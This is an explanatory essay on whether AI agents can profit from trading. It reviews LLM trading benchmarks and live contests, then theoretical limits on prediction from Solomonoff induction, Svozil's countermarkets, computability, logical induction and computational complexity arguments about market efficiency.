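Using faster computers only to try more trading rules makes it more likely that some rule will fit past prices by chance. More intelligence may help by reducing the number of rules that need testing. An agent that understands why a clothing chain's profits rise might propose ten plausible rules instead of a thousand arbitrary ones, and would then need less evidence to trust any of them. But it would still have the same few decades of price history as everyone else.

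### Ten models and 300 Chinese shares

Zhu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, the AI company StepFun and other institutions, built a trading test that deals with both leakage and market exposure. Ten models each managed 1 million yuan in the shares of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, from January 2024 to April 10, 2026 (548 trading days). The models saw invented stock codes and day numbers in place of real names and dates. Zhu and colleagues also asked ten models to identify the shares and dates from the disguised data, and no model got both even approximately right in more than 1.5% of cases.

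To find out where the returns came from, Zhu and colleagues split each share's daily return into three parts:

return = common movement + (exposures × style returns) + remainder.

The common movement affects all the shares. A "style" is a characteristic, such as having risen recently or being unusually volatile, and its return is what shares with that characteristic earned that day. The remainder is specific to each share. A model's gain or loss from share selection is the sum of the remainders of the shares it held, weighted by how much of each it held.

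| Model | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Common movement | Style | Share selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | 1.13 | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | 0.98 | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | 1.15 | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | 0.98 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | 0.89 | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 |
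| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | 0.49 | +29.5 | +17.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | 0.29 | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4% | 0.19 | +38.5 | +23.1 | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | 0.10 | +39.5 | +27.5 | −61.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | −0.34 | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |

The total returns come from each model's median run. The last three columns are averages over all its runs, in percentage points, so they don't add up to the totals.

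An investor who held the index gained 36.9%. Five of the ten models gained more, mainly by holding volatile shares that had recently risen, which happened to do well in this period. Nine of the ten lost money on share selection, and the other came out about even. The four models with the worst selection results also traded most, turning over their portfolios between 73 and 101 times a year.

Even the best total could be luck. The information ratio is like the Sharpe ratio, but it uses the return above an index instead of the return above a deposit. Qwen's was 0.48, which over 2.2 years gives a t-statistic of only 0.7. At the same ratio, it would take about 17 years for the t-statistic to reach 2.

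Conventional machine-learning programs did about as well as the best language models. Zhu and colleagues trained 18 of these programs, and the best gained 86.6%, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.02, though the best of 18 may owe some of its gain to luck. The test withheld news and company accounts, so the language models couldn't use their ability to read. The results are fair evidence that the language models couldn't pick shares from price patterns, but they don't show how well the models would do with company filings.

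### Live trading contests

Live trading contests prevent leakage, and the best known is Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1. In its first season, six models received $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts for 17 days from October 18, 2025, with positions of up to 20 times their capital. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, Qwen3 Max made $2,232 and DeepSeek $489, while Claude Sonnet lost $3,081, Grok $4,531, Gemini $5,671 and ChatGPT $6,267. Together, the six lost 28% of their money. Fees were a large part of the problem. Gemini, for example, paid $1,331 in fees on 238 trades.

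A week before the competition ended, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) simulated a program that traded the same assets at random with similar borrowing, and it did as well as the leading model about 10% of the time. With six such programs trading independently, the chance that at least one would do that well is 47%. Qwen and DeepSeek lost most of their gains within days.

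The next round, called season 1.5, began on November 20, 2025, and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that follow the prices of US technology shares. Each model traded under four sets of rules, with a separate $10,000 account for each, making 32 accounts in all. ThinkAdvisor reports that only six accounts made a profit and that the combined value of all 32 fell by about a third. Grok 4.20 did best. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) puts its return at 34.6% under the rules that let it see its rivals' results, and 12.1% over all four accounts. The best result among 32 accounts is a poor measure of skill, since one of them is likely to do well by chance. The winner of the first season did not win again. Sina also notes that the first season did not compare the models with simply holding bitcoin, so nobody can separate the effect of the models' choices from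 that of the market's movement.

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports a longer trial of ten models, which began in April 2026. Each model started with $100,000 and traded currencies, precious metals and a US share index for six weeks. Qwen gained 9.9% and DeepSeek lost 15.1%, while GPT-5.4 took small positions and finished near where it started. Currencies have no general upward trend, so market exposure is a less likely explanation for these results than it would be for results from trading shares, although the models could also buy gold and the share index. Luck remains a likely explanation. The formula for t shows how skilled a trader would have to be for each test to detect that skill.

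| Test | Length | Sharpe ratio needed for t = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu and colleagues | 548 trading days | 1.4 |
| HKU Business School | 6 weeks | 5.9 |
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | 17 days | 9.3 |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | about 2 weeks | 10 |

The live contests revealed disastrous trading, but they are too short to identify a good trader. Even a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 2, which is excellent, would usually not stand out in any of them.

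The blog Flat Circle followed 11 trading contests between AI models. ThinkAdvisor reports that every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. This is roughly what one would expect if the models had no edge and paid fees. Jay Azhang, who founded Nof1, says that language models can't really make money by themselves and need elaborate software and data around them to have a chance. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, expects that the same agents would do better inside a top hedge fund, with its private research and cheaper trading.

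Public contests could also miss the best trading agents, because their owners would have good reason to trade with them instead of entering them. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, knows of no AI trading program with a lasting edge, but expects that when such programs start working, "you will not hear about it for a while".

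## Why no program can predict every market

Mathematicians have proved limits that apply to every trading program, however much time, memory and past data it has. The models in those contests may have traded poorly, but the limits also apply to the better models that will replace them. The proofs start from ideal predictors.

### Two ideal predictors

Laplace's demon is an imagined intellect that knows the laws of nature and has perfect measurements. It could calculate what every trader will do, and therefore next year's share prices, without studying markets.

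In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that knows no laws and sees only a record of the past. Write each day's price move as 1 for a rise and 0 for a fall. The predictor reads the string so far and gives a probability for the next symbol. Solomonoff's idea was to let every possible program make a forecast and to give short programs the most weight. If program i gives the string x a probability of μᵢ(x), the combined probability is

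ξ(x) = Σ w(i) μᵢ(x),

and the chance that the next symbol is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. The weight w(i) is 2^(−length of program i), so each extra bit halves it. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* describes a closely related version. Feed a computer that can run any program a series of fair coin flips as its input, and take the probability that its output starts with x. The flips are more likely to spell out a short program than a long one.

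Suppose there were only three programs. A 3-bit program always predicts a rise, a 5-bit program predicts alternating rises and falls, starting with a rise, and a 4-bit program always gives a rise a 50% chance. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/16. After a rise, a fall, a rise and a fall, the first program drops out because it assigned this record a probability of 0. The second assigned it a probability of 1 and the third 1/16, so the second now has eight times the weight of the third. The combined forecast is a 94% chance that the next move is a rise.

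*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that if any computable process generates the record, the forecasts converge to that process's true probabilities, with probability 1. A process is computable if some program that always finishes can calculate its probabilities. For a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time, the forecast for heads approaches 60%, not certainty. If the record follows a fixed rule, the probability that the predictor assigns to wrong next symbols is below 1/t at almost every step t, according to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011).

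The mixture's predictions would also be very useful for betting. A Kelly bettor at even money divides the bankroll between the two outcomes in proportion to their predicted probabilities. After n bets using the mixture, the bettor has 2^n × ξ(x) times the starting sum. Since ξ(x) is at least w(i) μᵢ(x), this is never less than w(i) times the wealth of someone who followed program i from the start. For a 20-bit program, w(i) is about one millionth, so the bettor using the mixture can fall at most about 20 doublings behind. If the program forecasts well enough to win 60% of bets, 20 doublings take about 690 bets, so the bettor using the mixture is never behind by more than about 690 bets' worth of growth. The bound holds for every record, including one that no computable process could have generated.

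Nobody can build this gambler, because it would need a list of all the programs that always produce a forecast. Some programs run forever without producing one, and no general method can identify all of these in advance, so no program can produce the list.

Solomonoff's weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program lengths. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a different language changes the bound on prediction errors only by a constant. When people object that the choice of language is arbitrary, the usual answer is that different versions converge as data accumulate. When they object that the ideal can't be computed, the usual answer is that real programs can approximate it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, finds that these answers conflict, because the computable approximations don't always converge.

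### A market made to defeat one trader

Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, proves that for every trading program, however good, there is a computable series of prices on which each position it takes loses money. The proof covers any program that reads the prices so far and always returns an exact number of shares to hold until the next price, with negative numbers for short positions. The program can take as long as it needs to run, and it pays no trading costs.

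Choose a starting price and a size of move, such as 10%. At each step the "countermarket" runs a copy of the trader's program on the prices so far to find its position, and then sets the next price:

- If the trader owns shares, the price falls by 10%.
- If the trader is short, the price rises by 10%.
- If the trader holds nothing, the price moves by 10% in a direction set by the date, up in one period and down in the next.

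The trader's gain in each period is its position times the change in price. Whenever the position is not zero, these two numbers have opposite signs, so the trader loses. The trader's program always finishes, so the countermarket's program does too, which makes the prices computable.

Svozil's example is a trader that owns one share in the first period, is short one share in the second and then holds nothing.

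| Period | Position | Opening price | Closing price | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| 2 | −1 | 90 | 99 | −9 |
| 3 | 0 | 99 | 108.9 | 0 |
| Total | | | | −19 |

Learning from these losses doesn't help. If the trader reverses its strategy after ten losses in a row, the copy inside the countermarket reverses at the same moment, and the price again moves against the trader. The trader can avoid losing only by holding nothing, which earns nothing. The countermarket doesn't even need the trader's orders as input. The trader's code determines the whole price path, so someone with that code could compute any length of the path in advance.

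The proof needs exact positions. If a program supplies only better and better approximations to its position, the countermarket may never be able to compute whether the position is exactly zero. Svozil shows that some such traders win in at least one period on every path of this kind. But each of them has a computable path on which its total gain never rises above zero.

### Who can beat whom

A trader that knows the market's program can make unlimited profit in the same market that ruins another trader. If the price always moves, the trader can use the program to calculate each move in advance and take the right side every time. On the path in the table, positions of −1, 1 and 1 gain 10 + 9 + 9.9 = 28.9. If the trader can borrow enough to hold ten times its wealth, each 10% move doubles its money, and $1 million becomes more than $1 trillion after 20 periods.

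These results are consistent because changing the order of "for every" and "there exists" changes the meaning of a claim. In rock-paper-scissors, for every choice there exists another that beats it, but no choice beats all the others.

| Claim | True? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For every trader, there exists a market in which it can't profit | Yes | Its countermarket |
| There exists a market in which every trader loses | No | A buyer and a short seller can't both lose on the same price move |
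| For every computable market whose price always moves, there exists a trader that always profits | Yes | It runs the market's program |
| There exists a trader that profits in every such market | No | It has a countermarket of its own |

If two programs have each other's code and each tries to simulate the other's current move before making its own, neither simulation ever finishes, so sharing the code doesn't produce a winner.

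### Putnam, Gold and Legg

Svozil presents the theorem as a new version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam used in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam thought such a rule should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable. No rule can meet both conditions. For any computable rule, one can construct a sequence in which each symbol is one to which the rule assigned a probability of no more than 50%. The sequence is computable, but the rule never detects its pattern. Putnam concluded that a "cleverest possible" learning machine can't exist. Solomonoff's predictor eventually detects every computable pattern, so it can't itself be computable.

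Putnam believed that scientists escape the argument because they propose new theories and use the first one that has survived the evidence. Sterkenburg replies that this works only if someone proposes the right theory, and that any computable way of proposing theories has the same weakness as Carnap's rule. If human reasoning is computable, the argument applies to people too.

In papers of 1965 and 1967, E. Mark Gold studied learners that see more and more of a sequence and keep guessing which program generates it. He proved that no computable learner can eventually settle on a correct program for every computable sequence of 0s and 1s, even if it doesn't have to know when it has done so. But a learner can succeed if the sequence comes from a restricted class whose members a single program can list and calculate. It guesses the program for the first sequence on the list that fits the data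 so far, and moves down the list whenever its guess fails. Only finitely many wrong guesses come before a correct one, so the learner eventually stops changing its guess.

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg showed that for any predictor program, a slightly longer program can generate a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. A simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequences. Guessing at random doesn't help much, because the sequence can always continue with the symbol the predictor is least likely to guess. The predictor is then right at most about half the time.

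Legg also shows that, for any number n, some predictor about n bits long eventually gets every symbol right in any sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate. Its designer must build in the number of programs up to that length that never get stuck. No program can calculate this number for every n, so there is no general recipe for building these predictors, even though they exist.

### Will the price ever rise?

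Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem, and Svozil turns it into a question about prices. Suppose the price in a market depends on a program A, so that in each period t it is $1 if A has not stopped within t steps and $2 if it has. Anyone can work out the price on a given date by running A for that many steps. But no method can determine for every A whether the price will ever rise, because such a method would solve the halting problem.

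For example, A might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. The price then rises only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false. An agent might prove the conjecture and so answer this question, but no single method can answer all questions of this kind.

It can't safely give up after a set time either. As n grows, the longest running time among programs of at most n bits that eventually stop outgrows every function of n that a computer can calculate. So no program can calculate, for every n, how long to wait before concluding that the price will stay at $1. Svozil uses a similar argument to show that no method can always determine whether a given trading program will ever make a profit, even when the price rises by one unit each period.

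The argument depends on asking whether the price will ever rise, with no deadline. Most bets have an expiry date. A computer can determine whether this market's price will rise by the end of 2030 if it runs A for enough steps, though the calculation may take too long to be useful. Someone who bets that the price will never rise can't collect by waiting, because on every date the price might still rise later.

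### Prices that follow a fair coin

A countermarket depends on the trader's code. A market that moves by fair coin flips doesn't, and every strategy still has an expected gain of zero. If a price P is equally likely to rise or fall by a fraction ε, a position of w shares has an expected gain of

½ × wεP − ½ × wεP = 0.

This is true whatever happened before and however the trader chose w, even by a private coin flip. The expected total gain over a fixed number of periods is still zero. Take the first two periods of Svozil's example again, with a starting price of 100 and moves of 10%.

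| First move | Second move | Gain on one share owned | Gain on one share short | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | Up | +10 | −11 | −1 |
| Up | Down | +10 | +11 | +21 |
| Down | Up | −10 | −9 | −19 |
| Down | Down | −10 | +9 | −1 |

The four totals add up to zero, so the strategy's gain on its one winning path equals its combined losses on the other three. The third row is the strategy's countermarket.

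A trader may still get lucky, but Svozil also bounds the chance of this. If a trader's losses can never exceed C, the chance of being ahead by K or more at any time before a fixed date is at most C/(C + K). With $1 million at risk, the chance of ever being $99 million ahead is at most 1%. Both results hold even if the trader is not computable. Solomonoff's ideal predictor would soon learn that the chance of a rise is 50%, but this knowledge would give it no advantage, because the remaining uncertainty is irreducible, even with more computing power.

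No finite price history can prove that a market is of this kind, because some program could have produced exactly the same prices. An agent that finds no pattern in a share price has therefore not shown that none exists.

### A computable substitute

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a predictor that a computer can run, because it has to meet a weaker standard than Solomonoff's. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. A claim about the 87,653rd digit of π, for example, is uncertain only to someone who hasn't done the calculation.

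Garrabrant and colleagues' predictor acts as a market maker. Every day it posts a price between $0 and $1 for shares in each statement, and a share is worth $1 if the statement is true. A slow process publishes proofs as the market runs. A trader "exploits" this market, making unlimited profit from a limited stake, if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can set prices so that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market. "Efficiently computable" means that the time the trader takes to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

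Many other good properties follow from this guarantee. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that if an efficient method could detect a pattern that the prices persistently failed to reflect, a trader could use it to exploit the market. The prices must therefore come to reflect every such pattern. If no efficient method can predict the late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. A trader with enough computing power to work out the digits could still buy shares in the correct ones at 10 cents and collect $1 each, because the guarantee covers only efficient traders.

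The algorithm repeats four steps every day:

1. It runs the first n programs on a list that contains every efficient trader, where n is the number of the day.
2. It scales down their trades so that none can lose more than its budget.
3. It adds the trades together, giving less weight to traders further down the list and to larger budgets, to make one combined trader.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true.

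The combined trader's gains over all time then add up to less than $1. The fourth step works because traders have to change their orders gradually as prices change. If a trader would buy at 40 cents and sell at 60, it does neither at some price in between. Like Svozil's countermarket, this market maker runs the traders' programs before it sets the price. But it can't choose which statements are true, so it defeats traders by offering prices that are hard to improve on.

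A market can rule out unlimited profit and still have a very high limit. The proof implies that trader number k on the list, with a budget of b dollars, can gain less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars once the algorithm has started to include it. With a budget of $1, the limit is $6,144 for trader number 10 and about $6.6 trillion for trader number 40.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It tests one set of prices after another until it finds one that works, and to check each set it goes through every combination of true and false for the statements the traders want to trade. For 100 statements, that is about 10^30 combinations. Any predictor that meets their standard, however fast, will eventually price each provable statement close to $1, but no computable formula gives how long that will take for each statement.

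### Predictors inside the world they predict

Laplace's demon faces a further difficulty if it is part of the world it predicts. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves that for every device that predicts, observes or remembers, there is a yes-or-no question that it can't be guaranteed to answer correctly. Suppose a computer must display "yes" or "no" at noon to answer whether it will display "no" at noon. Either answer will be wrong. The same problem can arise with questions about tomorrow. In a world with fixed laws, some states of the world tomorrow can follow only from a "no" at noon, and the computer can't reliably say whether tomorrow's state will be one of these, even if someone writes the correct answer into its program beforehand.

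This limit would apply even in a finite universe without chaos, as *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) points out, and it doesn't depend on quantum physics or slow computers. But Wolpert notes that it is often irrelevant in practice, because people want answers to particular questions, and for any single question, some device can answer it. The agent's forecast of a drug trial, for example, doesn't affect whether the drug works.

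The limit could matter for a forecast that traders see and react to, but a correct forecast may still exist if their reaction changes gradually with the forecast. Suppose that publishing a probability p of a price rise makes the true probability 0.8 − 0.5p, because the forecast leads some traders to buy early. A forecast of 80% would make the true probability 40%. An agent that understands the reaction can instead publish a forecast of about 53%, which remains correct after traders react.

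### What the worst case says about real markets

A countermarket is an extremely unusual market. If a trader takes a position on each of the 252 trading days in a year, and the price always moves by the same percentage, there are 2^252, or about 7 × 10^75, possible sequences of rises and falls. Exactly one of them makes every position lose. Nothing makes real prices follow that sequence, because they result from the orders of many people, most of whom don't have the trader's code.

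Competition would also tend to destroy a countermarket. Anyone else with the code could predict every move and double their money repeatedly, and their orders would soon change the prices. Svozil accepts that the construction need not describe a market in economic equilibrium.

Real markets do contain some opponents. A dealer who sees an order before quoting a price can move the price against it without knowing anything about the program that sent it. Other traders can also learn to exploit an agent whose habits are easy to guess. But these opponents have to make money themselves, and they can push a price only so far before others trade against them. They are a problem for a predictable agent, but a much milder one than a market that opposes every position.

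The theorems refute any claim to have a program that profits in every market. Such a claim fails even without trading costs or deadlines, since Svozil's proof gives the trader free trades and unlimited time. Machine-learning researchers similarly say there is no "free lunch", because every learning method relies on assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others, as Sterkenburg explains. A successful trading program must therefore depend on something about its market, such as trends that tend to continue, a reward for bearing risk, or information that others lack.

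Svozil suggests checking for such dependence by running the program again on the same prices in reverse order. A program that buys a share at 100 and holds it to 121 makes 21, but on the reversed record it loses 21. It may still be a good program for a market that usually rises. The LessWrong reader's claim of 2% a day was about the real market, and whether an agent can earn that much there depends on that market's regularities, which none of these theorems identify.

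## What limited computing power leaves undiscovered

A real market may contain a pattern that some program could exploit, even though nobody finds that program in time to use it. There are far too many possible trading rules to test them all, even among very simple ones, so this conclusion doesn't depend on any theorem about uncomputability.

### Counting the rules

Suppose a trader decides whether to hold a share for the next day based only on whether it rose or fell on each of the last n days. For n = 3, there are 2^3 = 8 possible histories, such as up, up, down. A trading rule specifies one of two choices, hold or stay out, for each history, so there are 2^8 = 256 different rules. In general, there are 2^n histories and 2^(2^n) rules.

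| Days remembered | Histories | Rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | a number with 315,653 digits |

A computer that tests a billion rules a second could test all the five-day rules in about four seconds, but would need 585 years for the six-day rules.

A trader can find the rule that would have made the most money without testing every rule separately. In one pass through the data, the trader can group past days by the history that came before them and add up the next-day returns in each group. The most profitable rule would have been to own the share only after histories with a positive total. The number of rules is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to find the best one.

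An agent runs out of data before it runs out of computing power. Fifty years of prices cover about 12,600 trading days. If each day is recorded only as a rise or a fall, each ten-day history occurs about 12 times on average, but at least 98% of the possible 20-day histories never occur, so the record gives no direct evidence about what follows them.

### Maymin's argument

Maymin (2009), in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, tied the search for trading rules to an open question in computer science, whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Checking that a route visits every capital in Europe within a week is easy, for example, but finding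 such a route may be much harder. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would provide one for all the others.

Checking whether a given rule made money takes one pass through the data. Maymin argues that if P = NP, investors could also find every profitable rule quickly and trade on it until the profit disappeared. If P ≠ NP, the search would need more computing power than investors have as price records lengthened, and some profitable patterns would remain in the prices.

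Maymin recognizes that the grouping method above solves the problem for a single share, so he adds conditions. The same rule must apply to many shares, the investor has a fixed budget and can't borrow, and the number of past days the rule uses grows with the length of the record. Choosing what to buy then becomes the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete. Suppose an investor with $100 can choose among three purchases.

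| Purchase | Cost | Profit | Profit per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $60 | $9 | 15 cents |
| B | $50 | $7 | 14 cents |
| C | $50 | $7 | 14 cents |

An investor who buys the best bargain first buys A and has too little left for anything else. Buying B and C instead would make $14. The number of possible combinations grows from eight with three possible purchases to about 2 × 10^90 with 300.

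The reverse claim is that an efficient market would make P equal to NP. Maymin's argument for it requires a kind of linked order that exchanges didn't offer. Maymin represents each variable in a logic puzzle with a share. To encode "a or b or not c", a trader places linked orders to buy A, buy B or sell C, and the first one to go through cancels the other two. A long puzzle becomes many such sets of orders. Maymin argues that if some combination of trades would fill them all at a guaranteed profit, traders in an efficient market should find it quickly and so solve the puzzle.

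### Worst cases and real markets

The argument doesn't prove that markets are efficient if and only if P = NP. If a share price moves by fair coin flips, no rule has an edge, and the market is efficient whether or not P = NP. The reverse claim also relies on too strict a definition of efficiency. Fama's weak form requires only that trading on past prices earns no excess return, not that traders solve every puzzle someone hides in a set of small orders.

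The knapsack problem is also easier than its classification suggests. An investor who can buy fractions of shares can simply buy those with the highest profit per dollar first. In the example, buying all of A and four fifths of B makes $14.60. Even if the investor must buy whole shares, a standard method solves the problem by filling in a table with one entry for each combination of share and possible amount of money. For 300 shares priced in whole cents and a budget of $1 million, the table has 30 billion entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. The problem becomes hard only when the prices have very many digits.

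Maymin suggests a look-back window that grows with the price record, at one twentieth of its length, which is 630 days for fifty years of daily prices. Practically every 630-day history is unique, so the most profitable rule is just a list of which past days were good. That rule would have made a fortune in the past but doesn't help predict what happens tomorrow.

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method solves every case of an NP-complete problem, but most of the cases that people meet may still be easy. In *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that people now rarely hit a problem they can't solve unless they go looking for one. In another post on the blog, *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he asks what P = NP would still make possible, apart from breaking codes, that other methods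 don't already achieve.

Maymin replies that approximate methods matter less in finance, because even if 99% of strategies fail, investors still badly want the remaining 1%. But in the knapsack version of the problem, a method that comes within 1% of the best possible profit would find almost all the money.

The paper's evidence is thin too. Maymin predicts that undiscovered patterns will become more profitable as records grow. He tests this on momentum, which means buying the tenth of shares that rose most over the past six months and selling short the tenth that did worst. The strategy returned −6.56% in 1927–40, 3.65% in 1941–65 and 5.10% in 1965–89, while the main US database grew from 125,000 monthly records to 1.75 million. Three periods are too few to separate the effect of more data from everything else that changed over those decades.

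Whether P equals NP is still unknown. On December 3, 2026, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics and advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon (Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026). AI had settled a related question ten days earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about how many additions and multiplications certain formulas require. Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that researchers have considered this question a "warmup" for P versus NP since the late 1970s. But even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that markets are inefficient, for the reasons above.

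A paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) builds on Maymin's claim by arguing that if P = NP, companies could easily detect cheating on secret agreements, which would make collusion last. Together, the two results would mean that markets can be efficient or competitive but not both, though this conclusion is no stronger than Maymin's claim.

*Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of difficulty. It proves that using all available market information is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. It concludes that markets are efficient in practice because traders can't do the calculations needed to beat them. The disagreement is largely about the word "efficient". If a pattern exists but nobody can find it, prices don't reflect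 everything in the record, but nobody can profit from the gap.

### Efficient for whom?

In *A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (2009), Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola define efficiency relative to resources such as time or memory. A market is efficient with respect to certain resources if no strategy that uses only those resources can make a profit. The same market can then be efficient for a person with a laptop and inefficient for a hedge fund.

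They illustrate this with traders who remember only the last m price changes. Suppose a price repeats this seven-day pattern of changes:

−1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 2.

A trader who remembers two days sees a fall followed by a rise three times in each cycle. The next change is −1 twice and 2 once, so the best guess is a fall. The trader can predict all the other changes with certainty, and so is right on six days out of seven. Remembering three or four days doesn't help, because the same four changes come before both a fall and the rise of 2. A trader who remembers five days is always right.

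Sometimes a trader needs only one more day of memory to gain an edge. Suppose a price moves by fair coin flips for three days. On the fourth day it rises if the previous three included an even number of falls, and falls otherwise. Then the cycle repeats with new flips. A trader with a two-day memory has no edge, because any two consecutive moves are useless for predicting the next one. A trader who remembers three days and applies the rule every day is right 62.5% of the time, even without knowing where the cycle starts. Hasanhodzic and colleagues prove that a market like this exists for every length of memory.

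### Profiting from traders with short memories

The second part of their model lets trading change the price pattern. If a trader correctly guesses the direction of a move, that move becomes one unit smaller, and if the guess is wrong, it becomes one unit larger. When the two-day trader is finished with the seven-day pattern above, the changes are

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.

The trader has removed the six predictable moves and made the seventh bigger. Hasanhodzic and colleagues call such growth a bubble. In one simulation, traders with a three-day memory produced a bubble in a random 20-day pattern after 16 rounds of trading.

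Traders with short memories can also create profits for others. In the paper's main example, the price pattern has two similar halves. Each half contains a large move of size 30 and ends with a move whose direction depends on which half it is in. At first, even a trader with a long memory can't tell the halves apart. Such a trader can at best predict the two large moves, for a gain of 2 per cycle, where the gain is the number of correct guesses minus wrong ones.

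A trader with a short memory can predict the large move only in the first half, and trading on it shrinks that move from 30 to 29. The smaller move now distinguishes the first half from the second. A long-memory trader who arrives afterward can therefore predict the two final moves as well, which raises the gain from 2 to 4. If another long-memory trader had come first, both large moves would have shrunk to 29, the halves would still look the same, and the gain would have stayed at 2.

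The example proves that weaker traders can make a market more profitable for stronger ones, but not that this happens often. The model has one asset and no trading costs, and the traders take turns. Hasanhodzic and colleagues defend the turn-taking by noting that some popular strategies update only once a month, which gives faster traders time to exploit the changes.

Traders' own rules may also make prices hard to predict. *Towards Understanding the Predictability of Stock Markets from the Perspective of Computational Complexity* (Aspnes, Fischer and colleagues) models a market in which each trader picks a strategy at random at the start and then follows it mechanically, and the price rises when buyers outnumber sellers. With many traders but few strategies, a polynomial-time program can estimate the chance of a rise, because past prices provide evidence of how many traders follow each strategy.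 With many strategies, prediction is at least as hard as any problem in NP. A real share price could therefore be largely determined in advance but look random to every polynomial-time forecaster.

Aspnes and colleagues present this only as a possibility. They simulated traders who either followed or opposed the recent trend. In one version, about a quarter of the price charts looked strikingly like those of technology shares, but they judged the resemblance by eye.

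### Derivatives with hidden flaws

Hard problems may rarely arise in markets by accident, but some sellers have a motive to create them. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012; first circulated in 2009) examines derivatives, which are contracts whose payoff depends on other assets or events.

"Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products" begins with an artificial contract that contains a large number. The contract pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole percentage, matches the last digit of one of the number's prime factors. A seller who multiplied 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977 knows that the contract pays at 3% or 9%. A buyer has to factor the number to learn this. That is easy with eight digits, but no known method could factor a well-chosen 1,000-digit number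 in a reasonable time.

Products built from mortgages can have a similar flaw. Suppose each product pools 100 loans, each with a 50% chance of default, and pays a fixed sum unless more than 65 of them default. If the seller hasn't rigged the pool, the product fails to pay about once in 1,100 cases. But a seller who knows that certain types of loan always default can put 30 of these "lemons" in a pool, which raises the chance of failure to 45%.

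Buyers can see which loans are in each product, but not which types are lemons. With unlimited computing power, a buyer could check every possible group of loan types to see whether any appears together too often in some of the products. Honest random pooling would almost never produce such a cluster, so finding one would expose the seller. Crude clusters are easy to spot, but in a large portfolio a careful seller can spread the lemons so that no known polynomial-time method can detect the cluster.

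Arora and colleagues estimate how much the lemons reduce the value of what buyers receive. The table applies their formulas, without constant factors, to a portfolio with 100 lemon types, 10,000 loans per product, and ten times as many loan types as products. Losses are measured in units of roughly one loan type's value. Without derivatives, the loss would be 100.

| Product | Honest pooling | Booby-trapped |
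| --- | --- | --- |
| Pays a fixed sum or nothing | 10 | 316 |
| Pays less as defaults increase | 0.1 | 3.2 |

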